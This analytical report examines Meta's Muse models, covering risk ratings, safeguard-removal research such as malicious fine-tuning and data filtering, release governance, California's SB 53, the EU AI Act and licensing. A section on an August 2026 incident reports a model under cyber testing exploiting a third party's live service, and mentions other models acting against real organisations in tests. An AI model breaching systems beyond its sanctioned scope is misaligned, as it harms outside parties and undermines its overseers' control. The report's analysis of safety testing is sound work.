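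Two more closed versions followed. In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) again gave a high rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and a lower one after them. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) stated that Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity before safeguards either, which took the series from one area of serious concern to two within about ten weeks.

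Meta's first open release in the series, Muse Glimmer, was much smaller, with 30 billion weights. Meta made it by distilling Muse Spark. Meta explains in the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, that Glimmer falls outside the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in every area.

Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Glimmer itself. Glimmer scored 37 per cent on a virology test and 80 per cent on questions about laboratory protocols, compared with 50 and 87 per cent for Muse Spark. On a broader test of biological knowledge, the gap was only two points. Meta inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark, a stronger model that had received the same ratings.

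That inference has a weakness, because Muse Spark got its moderate cyber rating as a closed service, without hostile fine-tuning, while anyone can retrain Glimmer. A smaller model could in principle be more dangerous after specialised training than a larger one without it. The risk is probably low, given Glimmer's size, but Meta could have checked by training Glimmer on hacking exercises and testing it again. Meta reports no such test in the card.

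Meta also argued that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because larger open models were more capable. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, outscored Glimmer on all six biology and chemistry tests in the card. The argument is fair for a model this far behind. Meta had not relied on a comparison with existing models when it rated Muse Spark.

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model 27 times Glimmer's size. In its release notice, Meta mentions additional safety training and strong safeguards "across risk categories measured". The notice doesn't give the ratings before and after safeguards, describe any test of a retrained version or name an outside tester. Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will be "available soon".

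| Model | Release | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Closed | High for chemical and biological risk | Moderate or lower | Excluded from the assessment |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | High not ruled out for chemical and biological risk or cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | Not needed for a closed release without customer fine-tuning |
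| Muse Glimmer | Open | Moderate or lower; two of three ratings inferred | No separate rating | None reported in the card |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | Not given in the release notice | "Met the thresholds" | Not mentioned in the release notice |

Meta describes Muse Spark Open as the open-weight version of Muse Spark. Meta had rated the first Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, and some of those safeguards existed only in Meta's own service. If the open version had the same abilities, it began with the same rating.

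Meta could have weakened those abilities, made the safeguards withstand retraining, or judged the model against open models that people could already download. The phrase "met the thresholds" fits all three explanations, though each would need different evidence.

The timing of the full report matters more for an open-weights model than for a closed one, because people will already have the weights by the time outside experts can check the report. The framework only requires Meta to publish a report "in a timely manner" in connection with a release, and it makes no exception for releases that Meta can't undo.

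### Do safeguards survive fine-tuning?

An open model can be safe because even a determined attacker couldn't make it seriously dangerous, or because its safeguards are hard to remove. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a test that OpenAI ran before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, which it called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from a score. The model could browse the web while it worked. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag exercises in a setting where it could write and run code.

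OpenAI then compared the retrained model with its own models and other companies' models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for biology and cybersecurity. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it was not far ahead of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

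OpenAI's method is close to what Meta's framework requires for open weights, and OpenAI published it before Meta wrote that requirement. The results are good evidence because the testers had more expertise and better training tools than most attackers would, but they don't show that any safeguard survived. The models passed because their capabilities were too limited, even after their refusals were removed. A developer that keeps publishing stronger models will eventually be unable to rely on that.

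The *Deep Ignorance* study of 2025, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested the second possibility. The researchers removed text about biological threats from a model's training data instead of teaching it to refuse afterwards. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and then attacked them by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, outperforming safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. The filtering did no measurable harm to the models' other abilities.

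This is the best result so far for keeping certain knowledge out of a model, which Zuckerberg suggested to Patel in April 2024. Filtering works because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge and teach it to the model, rather than just remove a refusal to recover knowledge the model already has.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool. Someone who runs a model at home can connect it to the web or give it a folder of papers. OpenAI's test, which let the model browse, would therefore be a better way to assess a filtered model than a test without outside sources. Muse Spark Open also has more than 100 times as many weights as the models in the study, and a more capable model may be able to work out some of what its developer removed.

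Meta has said that it also filtered Muse Spark's training data, but it still rated the model high for chemical and biological risk before adding other safeguards. Filtering may have reduced the risk, but evidently not enough by itself. The problem may also get harder as models grow. Researchers who removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models found that larger models had a wider gap between what they would do with safeguards and what they could do without them.

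A newer test shows how much a closed model can depend on protections that would not be released with its weights. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of an OpenAI model with the same underlying weights but different safeguards. With all the protections of the public service, the model refused every request for help evading the screening for suspicious DNA orders. An early version tested without the separate biological filters rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request even without those filters.

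SecureBio did not try to fine-tune the refusals away, so those in the new version might not have lasted long against an attacker. The test is still useful for Meta's purposes because it shows that testing only the finished service would have made the model look very well protected and revealed almost nothing about the weights. The 98 per cent BioTIER score for Meta AI has the same limitation.

Developers don't have to run any of these tests before publishing weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* said that release decisions based on a company's own framework rely on "a moving target", and pointed out that DeepSeek and Alibaba had published comparable open models without presenting comparable evaluations. The "moving target" criticism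 applies to Meta's cut-offs, which Meta chose and can change. But a published cut-off gives outsiders something to compare with the company's results.

### The August 2026 intrusion

On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems during a test. According to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, this was the third disclosure in recent weeks of an AI model improperly accessing an outside company's systems, after those by OpenAI and Anthropic.

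Irregular was running the test for Meta. According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta said a "misconfiguration" by Irregular had given the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in a third party's service. Irregular said the episode involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that it was writing a paper on how to contain such tests. Meta said it was investigating and would publish a report.

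The incident happened inside a testing programme, and nobody outside had obtained the model's weights, so it isn't an example of harm from open release. It also doesn't prove that the model would have crossed Meta's cyber threshold. To count towards a high rating under Meta's examples, a model would have to complete an attack across a well-defended network undetected, or exploit a critical flaw in popular software. Meta's short account of the intrusion doesn't show that the model did either.

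The intrusion is still relevant to the tests because the model exploited a flaw in a working service that nobody had prepared as an exercise, which is more informative than another point on a benchmark. Less than a month earlier, Meta had reported that it could not rule out a high cyber rating for Muse Spark 1.1 before safeguards, so the intrusion fits Meta's own assessment that its models' cyber abilities were becoming a concern.

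It is harder to tell whether the model was misbehaving. Testers had set it to work on hacking, and it may have treated the outside service as part of the exercise. If so, it misunderstood its limits but was not trying to escape them. If it identified the target as real and carried on, the incident would be evidence for Meta's loss-of-control tests, in which Muse Spark had already shown a high rate of harmful actions. Meta would need to examine the model's reasoning and instructions to tell which happened.

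The testers' mistake also shows a practical problem with Meta's plan for open weights. To find the upper limit of what a model can do, Meta has to remove its refusals, train it to attack and give it good tools. This makes the tested version more dangerous than the one Meta plans to publish, and a fault in the test environment can expose other people to it. That week, the UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had acted against real people and organisations during cyber tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

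Better containment would solve the laboratory's problem but would not help with published weights, because a person who downloads a model usually runs it on a computer connected to the internet and can choose its targets. Meta announced Muse Glimmer five days after the disclosure, Chan and Ortutay reported. The card's cyber rating for Muse Glimmer was based on the model being weaker than the first Muse Spark.

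In the 2026 framework, Meta lists involvement in "a major incident" as one reason to update a model's preparedness report, but doesn't define the term. A break-in at another company seems a reasonable example, and the updated report would be the natural place to say which safeguards were active, what the model had been told and whether the break-in changed the model's rating.

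## Who decides on a release and what can hold Meta to its rules

Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk use the test results to decide whether to release a model. The 2025 framework left the final judgement to unnamed senior staff. Meta named the two posts in April 2026, which at least made it clear who is responsible if a release goes wrong.

### From risk assessment to approval

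Under the 2026 framework, Meta staff start preparing for this decision early by writing down what they expect the model to do, how much computing power it will need and how Meta plans to deploy it, including whether Meta will publish the weights. They also choose comparable models and track the new model's progress against them. People from engineering, product management, security, law and policy may contribute to the risk assessment, and Meta brings in outside experts where it thinks they are needed.

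The two officials then rate the model's risk without safeguards. That rating determines the protections the model needs before Meta can consider deploying it. Once staff have added those protections, they assess the residual risk, usually by working out how much the protected model could still help with a threat scenario. The research or product teams review the result, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed".

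At the last step, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. The procedure doesn't list rejection as an option, though an official with doubts can keep asking for more work, which may amount to a refusal. The same officials approve chatbots, which Meta can switch off, and open weights, which it can't recall after release.

Meta followed this sequence for Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026. It judged the residual risk moderate or lower and wrote in its report that "we therefore release" the model. The report's listed authors are an AI security team and the preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the models.

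### The Chief AI Officer's two jobs

Elsewhere in the framework, Meta describes the approval differently. The Director runs the risk assessments, reports and deployments, but releases go ahead "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". Under this wording the Director cannot release a model alone, and neither passage gives the Director a veto. If the Director wanted another month of tests and the Chief AI Officer wanted to launch, the Chief AI Officer could approve the release. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director and must make sure the Director has enough staff, money and computing power. The two assign the initial rating together, which gives the Director more formal influence at that stage, but Meta doesn't say what happens if they disagree.

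Alexandr Wang became Chief AI Officer in 2025. According to McKay's *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’*, Zuckerberg moved all of Meta's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs that year, and they report directly to him. Meta had spent $14.3 billion on a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, the company Wang founded.

Wang also promotes the models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, he called it the biggest jump in performance yet and said it was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding. Wang therefore has a strong interest in launching competitive models, and he decides whether they are safe enough to launch.

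Combining the jobs has some advantages, because the head of a laboratory knows its models and can order a delay that a separate safety office might only be able to recommend. But it leaves nobody independent of the launch with the authority to stop it. Meta requires a risk review for new launches across the company, and an internal governance team periodically checks its practices. Meta promises that team enough access and resources, but doesn't say that the team can overrule Wang.

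Meta also promises to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. All these reports will ultimately go to the governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. Meta makes no exception for a report that accuses one of those two officials.

The same officials confirm changes to the framework. The April version doesn't require the board's consent or a waiting period, and it doesn't stop them from changing a threshold while they are assessing a model. Meta dated the rewrite 7 April 2026, announced it the next day, and launched Muse Spark the same month. Before the rewrite, the action listed for Muse Spark's pre-safeguard rating was "Do not release", though the old rules would probably still have allowed the launch. Even so, Meta could replace the rule and release the model within a month without needing agreement from anyone outside Wang's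 line of command.

### The power promised to the board

Zuckerberg wrote in his August 2026 letter that Meta "is implementing" a structure that lets its independent directors approve the release criteria and review each release against them. Under that structure, Wang and the Director could no longer change the criteria by themselves.

How firmly this binds Meta depends on its legal form. Meta could write the power into its certificate of incorporation, which is hard to change, into its bylaws or a committee's charter, or into a board resolution, which the directors could reverse at their next meeting. Zuckerberg doesn't say which he has in mind or when the power takes effect. Axios's *Zuckerberg* reported only that the board would have the power.

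The board already had a committee that could take on the work. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) makes it responsible for helping the board with product compliance, including the development of AI. But the charter is two years older than the letter, and helping with compliance is a smaller job than approving release criteria. In the April framework, Meta mentions the board only as an overseer of product and regulatory compliance.

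Zuckerberg also doesn't say whether the directors will review a model before or after its release. Meta can't recall open weights, so a review after release could only prevent it from repeating a mistake.

It is unclear whether the new power covered Muse Spark Open. Meta did not mention the directors in its release notice of 15 October. They may have reviewed the model without an announcement, or the new structure may not have been in force. Meta had good reason to publicise a review two months after promising one, so the omission is weak evidence that none took place. It is also unclear whether "each model release" includes models that Meta considers outside the framework, such as Muse Glimmer, which it released on the same day as the letter.

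### Zuckerberg's votes

Zuckerberg acknowledged in the letter that Meta is "a founder-controlled company". Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) use the term "controlled company", which under stock exchange rules means that one person or group holds more than half the votes for electing directors. Nearly all of Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, while the ordinary shares that the public buys carry one. If he owns a fraction *s* of all the shares, and everyone else holds ordinary ones, his share of the votes is

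10*s* / (1 + 9*s*).

With 13.5 per cent of the shares, Mark Zuckerberg would have about 61 per cent of the votes, close to the figure in Meta's recent proxy statements. He can therefore elect or replace every director without anyone else's support.

The guidelines require a majority of independent directors, even though stock exchanges exempt controlled companies from that rule. But the exchange's independence test mainly concerns a director's employment and financial ties to the company, so a director who owes the seat to Zuckerberg can still pass it.

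The directors owe legal duties to the company and all its shareholders, and they could still refuse to approve weak criteria. If one resigned over an unsafe release, the publicity would hurt Zuckerberg and might help people suing Meta. The board could therefore restrain Wang or stop a rushed launch that Zuckerberg had not thought much about, but it would be much less able to stop a release he was determined to make.

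Meta has accepted stronger limits on Zuckerberg before. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The settlement required an independent privacy committee, and only a supermajority of the board could dismiss its members, so Zuckerberg could not simply remove one who disagreed with him. The FTC could enforce the arrangement. Zuckerberg has not announced comparable protection for directors who review AI models.

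### What each constraint could prevent

Meta's rules could fail if the company released a dangerous model or relaxed a threshold to allow its release. The company could also misuse them by citing danger to withhold a safe model. The table compares Meta's internal checks with two voluntary arrangements and two laws that apply to AI developers.

| Constraint | Releasing a dangerous model | Withholding a safe one | Relaxing the rule first |
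|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer and Director | Can delay it | Cannot be made to publish | They confirm the changes |
| Independent directors, once their power is in force | Could stop it if they review it in time | No stated power | Could refuse, but Zuckerberg can replace them |
| Seoul commitments | Cannot stop it | No effect | No effect |
| White House review | Cannot stop it while the programme is voluntary | No effect | No effect |
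| California's SB 53 | Fine afterwards | Fine for a misleading claim about catastrophic risk | Must publish the change and a justification |
| EU AI Act | Possible order to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe | No effect | Legal duties stay the same |

### The voluntary promises

Meta made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and followed them up with its 2025 framework. The commitments are quite strict as written. Companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

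This promise is plainer than the actions in the 2026 framework, though Meta could argue that the safeguards it requires have the same effect. No regulator can settle the dispute, because the commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. Companies also choose their own thresholds, so Meta can raise one without clearly breaking its promise.

The US government has tried to bring Meta into a review programme, which is also voluntary. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House called on Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing. Two months later, when Zuckerberg offered the government early copies of models, he argued against "a rigid process and review timeline" for every release. In September he distanced himself from calls for a coordinated slowdown and said each company had to make sure its own technology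 was safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). His proposals would give the government more information but let Meta decide whether to release a model.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The law requires that developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case.

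So Meta can break the law by ignoring its own rules. But Meta writes those rules, and the duty is only as strict as their wording. Meta has promised to "consider" attackers who can retrain a model, so the attorney general might have to prove that it had not considered them. Proving that safeguards were not "sufficient" would be easier after a disaster than before one.

The $1 million fine is tiny for Meta, which planned to spend about that much on capital projects every eight minutes in 2025. A public finding that Meta had broken its safety rules would probably cost it more than the fine. The law doesn't require a developer to get permission before a release, so any penalty for publishing dangerous weights would come after people had downloaded them.

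SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Meta could therefore relax a threshold, release the model and only then explain the change, but it could not legally keep the change secret. Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026, after the law took effect. The attorney general or a court would have to decide whether Meta's unexplained change log entry was an adequate justification.

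SB 53 handles staff complaints more carefully than Meta's framework does. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Staff can also take their concerns to the attorney general. These rules may be the most useful part of the law, because outsiders would otherwise struggle to find out if Meta had ignored a test result.

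It isn't certain that Muse Spark Open is large enough for the law to count it as a frontier model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token of text:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens.

With 42 billion active weights, Muse Spark Open would reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations after training on about 400 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. This estimate is inconclusive because reinforcement learning and other later training also count, and Meta gives no total in its release notice. But the model could well fall below the threshold, even though Meta applied its own framework to it. If it does, the attorney general would have a harder time using SB 53 to challenge the release.

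### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. By the same estimate, Muse Spark Open would exceed that threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model released in 2026.

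The Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some duties in Article 53, including documenting the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. The exemption ends when a model carries systemic risk, as Constantin pointed out. Its developer must provide that documentation, test the model against attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. Muse Spark Open might not qualify anyway, because the Act requires a free and open-source licence and Meta released the model on "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free.

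The European Commission can impose much larger penalties than California can. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more. Meta had roughly $200 billion in sales in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about $6 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers took effect in August 2026.

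The Act is therefore the only one of these outside constraints that lets a regulator order a model off the market. Its duties don't depend on Meta's framework, so Meta can't escape them by rewriting its thresholds. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, but it still has to comply with the Act.

But such an order would come too late for open weights, because a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before publishing them. Meta could also leave Europeans out of a model's licence, as it has done with some Llama models. That might keep law-abiding European companies from using the weights, but someone planning an attack could still download them.

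### No duty to publish

None of these constraints can force Meta to publish a safe model, and its own framework lets it keep even a model with the lowest risk rating closed. The directors' promised power covers releases, so a decision to keep the weights private might never come before them.

SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models. The attorney general could therefore seek a penalty if Meta claimed that such a model was too dangerous to publish while its own tests showed otherwise. Meta can avoid that risk by citing business reasons or giving no reason. Constantin reported that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about version 1.3. None of these rules required Meta to set a date for that decision or explain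 it.

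## Which models Meta has opened and which it has kept closed

None of these rules makes Meta publish or withhold a particular model, so the best evidence of its policy is what it has released. Between April 2025 and October 2026, Meta published the weights of four models in its two main families, Llama and Muse. It announced seven others without publishing their weights, and later opened a version of one of them. (Its researchers also released some smaller experimental models, which this record leaves out.)

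| Model | Date | Total weights | Release | Reason or plan Meta gave | Standing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 5 April 2025 | 109 billion and 400 billion | Open, Llama 4 licence | Openness is good for developers, Meta and the world | Behind the best closed models |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Previewed 5 April 2025 | About 2 trillion | Never released | Still in training | Ahead of some leading closed models on several science tests, according to Meta |
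| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | – | Closed | Hoped to open later versions | Fourth on one general index |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | – | Closed, with paid access for developers | Strong models at very low cost | Behind the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on one coding measure |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | About 5 August 2026 | 816 billion | Closed at first | Weights to follow in the coming weeks | Slightly above Muse Spark Open |
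| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | 30 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 licence | AI that runs on people's own devices | Much smaller than rivals' leading models |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | 816 billion | Closed | Undecided about the weights | Ahead of every Chinese model, according to Wang |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Larger than Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Meta does not open its strongest models | Among the best closed models |
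| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion | Open, Muse Model License | Everyone should have access to the best models | Best American open model, behind the Chinese leaders |

### Llama 4 and its missing teacher

Meta published Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on the day it announced them. Each model uses only 17 billion of its weights at each step, so it needs much less computation than if it used them all. The licence resembled those of earlier Llama models, and Meta repeated its 2024 argument for openness.

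The same day, Meta described a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with about 2 trillion weights. It was still in training, but Meta had already used it to train the smaller models through distillation. Meta said Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and other leading closed models on several tests of mathematics and science. So even at its last fully open launch, Meta had a stronger model that nobody could download, though the unfinished training was a good reason not to release it.

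Llama 4 had a poor reception. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had published benchmark scores from specialised versions it never released, and the version people could download did not perform as well. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained the models on the answers to benchmark questions, but an executive who has since left Meta called that claim "simply not true". Meta admitted using unreleased versions for the scores. That matters more to its record of openness than the disputed claim, because the weights it released were weaker than the scores implied.

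Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July, the New York Times reported that Wang and other senior staff had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model instead. Meta replied that its position on open source had not changed, and Zuckerberg told investors much the same two weeks later. In December, Bloomberg reported that Meta's next large model, code-named Avocado, might be closed.

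If the reports about Behemoth's performance are right, it is a weak example of Meta withholding a powerful system. Meta also didn't sell access to Behemoth or use it in its own apps, which it presumably would have done if the model were good but its weights were too valuable or too dangerous to publish.

### Muse Spark, closed from the start

Meta launched Avocado as Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a year and three days after Llama 4. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that Wang's team had built it over nine months and that Meta planned to release a version under an open-source licence. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In its announcement, Meta said only that it hoped to open-source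 future versions.

At first, most people could use Muse Spark only in the Meta AI app and on its website. Fortune (2026) called it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because outside developers can build products on those. The limited access was a sharp change for developers who had built projects on Llama. Llama 4 was still the newest model they could download from Meta's main series.

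Muse Spark came much closer to the leading closed models than Llama 4 had. According to FlowVideo AI's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins* (2026), it scored 52 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests, and ranked fourth behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was ahead of them in some areas. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that in Meta's own tests Muse Spark scored 42.8 per cent on a set of hard health questions, compared with 40.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. It also led narrowly on a test of web research. Meta stopped publishing weights at launch with the release that made it competitive with the leading laboratories again.

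Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July, 92 days after the first Muse Spark. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* that Meta had added a paid tier for developers, so outsiders could pay to build on the series but still could not download it. Zuckerberg said Meta was concentrating on "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost", meaning models that carry out tasks and handle images and sound as well as text. Meta said version 1.1 beat Google's latest Gemini model in coding and reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that it was behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one public coding leaderboard.

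### Muse Glimmer and a promise

In early August 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 alongside its coding agent, Muse Code, but at first kept the model's weights private. On 10 August, it released Muse Glimmer, the first open model in the Muse series.

Glimmer can run on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card, and Meta designed it for people who want AI agents on their own devices, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Reuters described it as much smaller than rivals' leading models. It was too small to end the lead that Reuters said Chinese companies had in open weights, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and models from Alibaba and DeepSeek performing about as well as the top American systems.

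Its licence, Apache 2.0, is the most generous Meta has given any model in this record. It is a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model, whatever the size of their business. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Meta called the licence "permissive".

Zuckerberg said the same day that developers would also get access to Muse Spark 1.2, and Wang wrote that Meta was preparing to release the model's weights. Meta said the release would happen in the coming weeks, but it took more than nine weeks.

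### Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder

Before it kept that promise, Meta launched two stronger series of closed models. The first, Muse Spark 1.3, came out on 2 September. Wang called it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model. Constantin reported Wang's comparisons but warned that they were hard to check, partly because developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks. Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights.

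The second, on 12 October, was Muse Wonder and a version called Muse Wonder Full, which Meta introduced as its most capable models. At launch, Meta offered Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers. It plans to bring Muse Wonder to its consumer assistant, starting with paying users, and to use it to develop specialised models for everyone else. Billions of people might eventually benefit from Muse Wonder that way, but none of these plans involves publishing its weights.

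Wang then said that Meta would not open its strongest models but would continue to release good open ones, according to IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026), a digest of other news coverage, adds that he cited safety among his concerns and described the practice as what Meta generally does, which leaves room for exceptions.

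Wang's rule differs from the one in Meta's framework because it depends on how a model ranks among Meta's own models. That rank doesn't establish how dangerous a model is, since a laboratory's strongest model could be fairly harmless and its second strongest could be dangerous. The rule also applies to any given model only temporarily, because the strongest model of October 2026 will eventually lose that position. In the reported remarks, Wang doesn't say what happens to it then.

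### Muse Spark Open

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, three days after Muse Wonder. It has about twice as many weights as the largest Llama 3.1 and more than any model Meta had published before. In July 2025 Zuckerberg had given such size as a reason for holding models back. Muse Spark Open needs a lot of memory, but it needs much less computation than the largest Llama 3.1 because it uses about a tenth as many weights at each step. Companies including Together AI, Groq and Fireworks AI offered to run it for customers from the first day.

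Meta's reasons for releasing Muse Spark Open included "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home" and its view that open weights helped safety work across the field. Meta also wrote that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", but Muse Spark Open was not Meta's best model. Meta acknowledged that it was less capable than Muse Wonder.

Because Muse Spark Open appeared after version 1.3, many observers suspected that it was a version of 1.3 that Meta had damaged while making it safer. Lambert (2026) thought this unlikely, and argued in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the open model was probably version 1.2 with extra safety training, in which case it had lost only one point on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta's engineers confirmed in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that it was version 1.2, and wrote that it shares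 its base model with Muse Spark 1.3. A base model is the result of the first stage of training, on a vast collection of data, before the developer trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

The release is more substantial than its version number suggests because the model is built on the same foundation as version 1.3. A company that wants something like 1.3 can start from this model, but it would have to supply the later training that made 1.3 better. Meta has not released the results of that training.

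Meta was right that no American open-weight model was more capable than Muse Spark Open in October 2026. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) cites Meta's benchmark table, in which the model scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents. Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, scored 31.1, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2. Lambert also ranked Meta's model first among American open models by a wide margin.

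Chinese open models were stronger overall. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, Kimi K3 scored 85 and Muse Spark Open 76.4, with two other Chinese models in between. On MCP-Atlas, Muse Spark Open outscored all the rivals Meta listed. That test gives a model a request in plain language, and the model has to work out which of 220 software tools to use and in what order. Lambert put Muse Spark Open's general performance near that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Meta's best open model trailed one that was already three months old.

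Lambert still expected many people to use it, because Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. He estimated that Meta's release and one from the American start-up Reflection had together roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

### The Muse Model License

Muse Spark Open has a stricter licence than Glimmer. Developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software without paying, and businesses can use it internally. The main commercial limit applies to companies that sell access to the model as a hosted service. According to Riley, they need a separate agreement with Meta once their gross revenue passes $20 million over a 12-month period.

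Lambert describes the limit as $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, counted across the company's whole business. A hosting company with $60 million in annual revenue would need Meta's agreement under Riley's version but not under Lambert's. Such a company would be safer assuming Riley's version.

Under either version, the Muse limit works differently from the one in Llama's licences. The Llama 3.2 licence set a limit of 700 million monthly users, measured in the calendar month before the model's release, so a company that grew past the limit later was unaffected. The Muse limit is low enough to apply to a medium-sized hosting company, but not to a large bank or retailer that runs the model for its own purposes.

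Few people own the hardware to run a model of this size, so most users will use it through a hosting company. If hosting companies have to pay Meta, their customers will probably pay some of the cost, even though the weights are free to download.

The other conditions mostly concern how people use the model:

- Products built on it must carry a label, "Built with Muse Spark Open" in Riley's account. Lambert notes that Meta made a similar demand for Llama and that almost nobody complied.
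- Users may not apply it to military purposes or critical infrastructure, and must accept a policy on acceptable use.
- The conditions also cover modified versions and the model's outputs, according to Lambert.

The last condition could affect developers who want to distil the model, and Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether they can safely do so. Developers who distil Glimmer don't face this uncertainty. The condition is also in tension with Zuckerberg's letter of two months earlier, in which he defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But Meta hasn't necessarily forbidden what he defended, since a licence can allow distillation with conditions attached.

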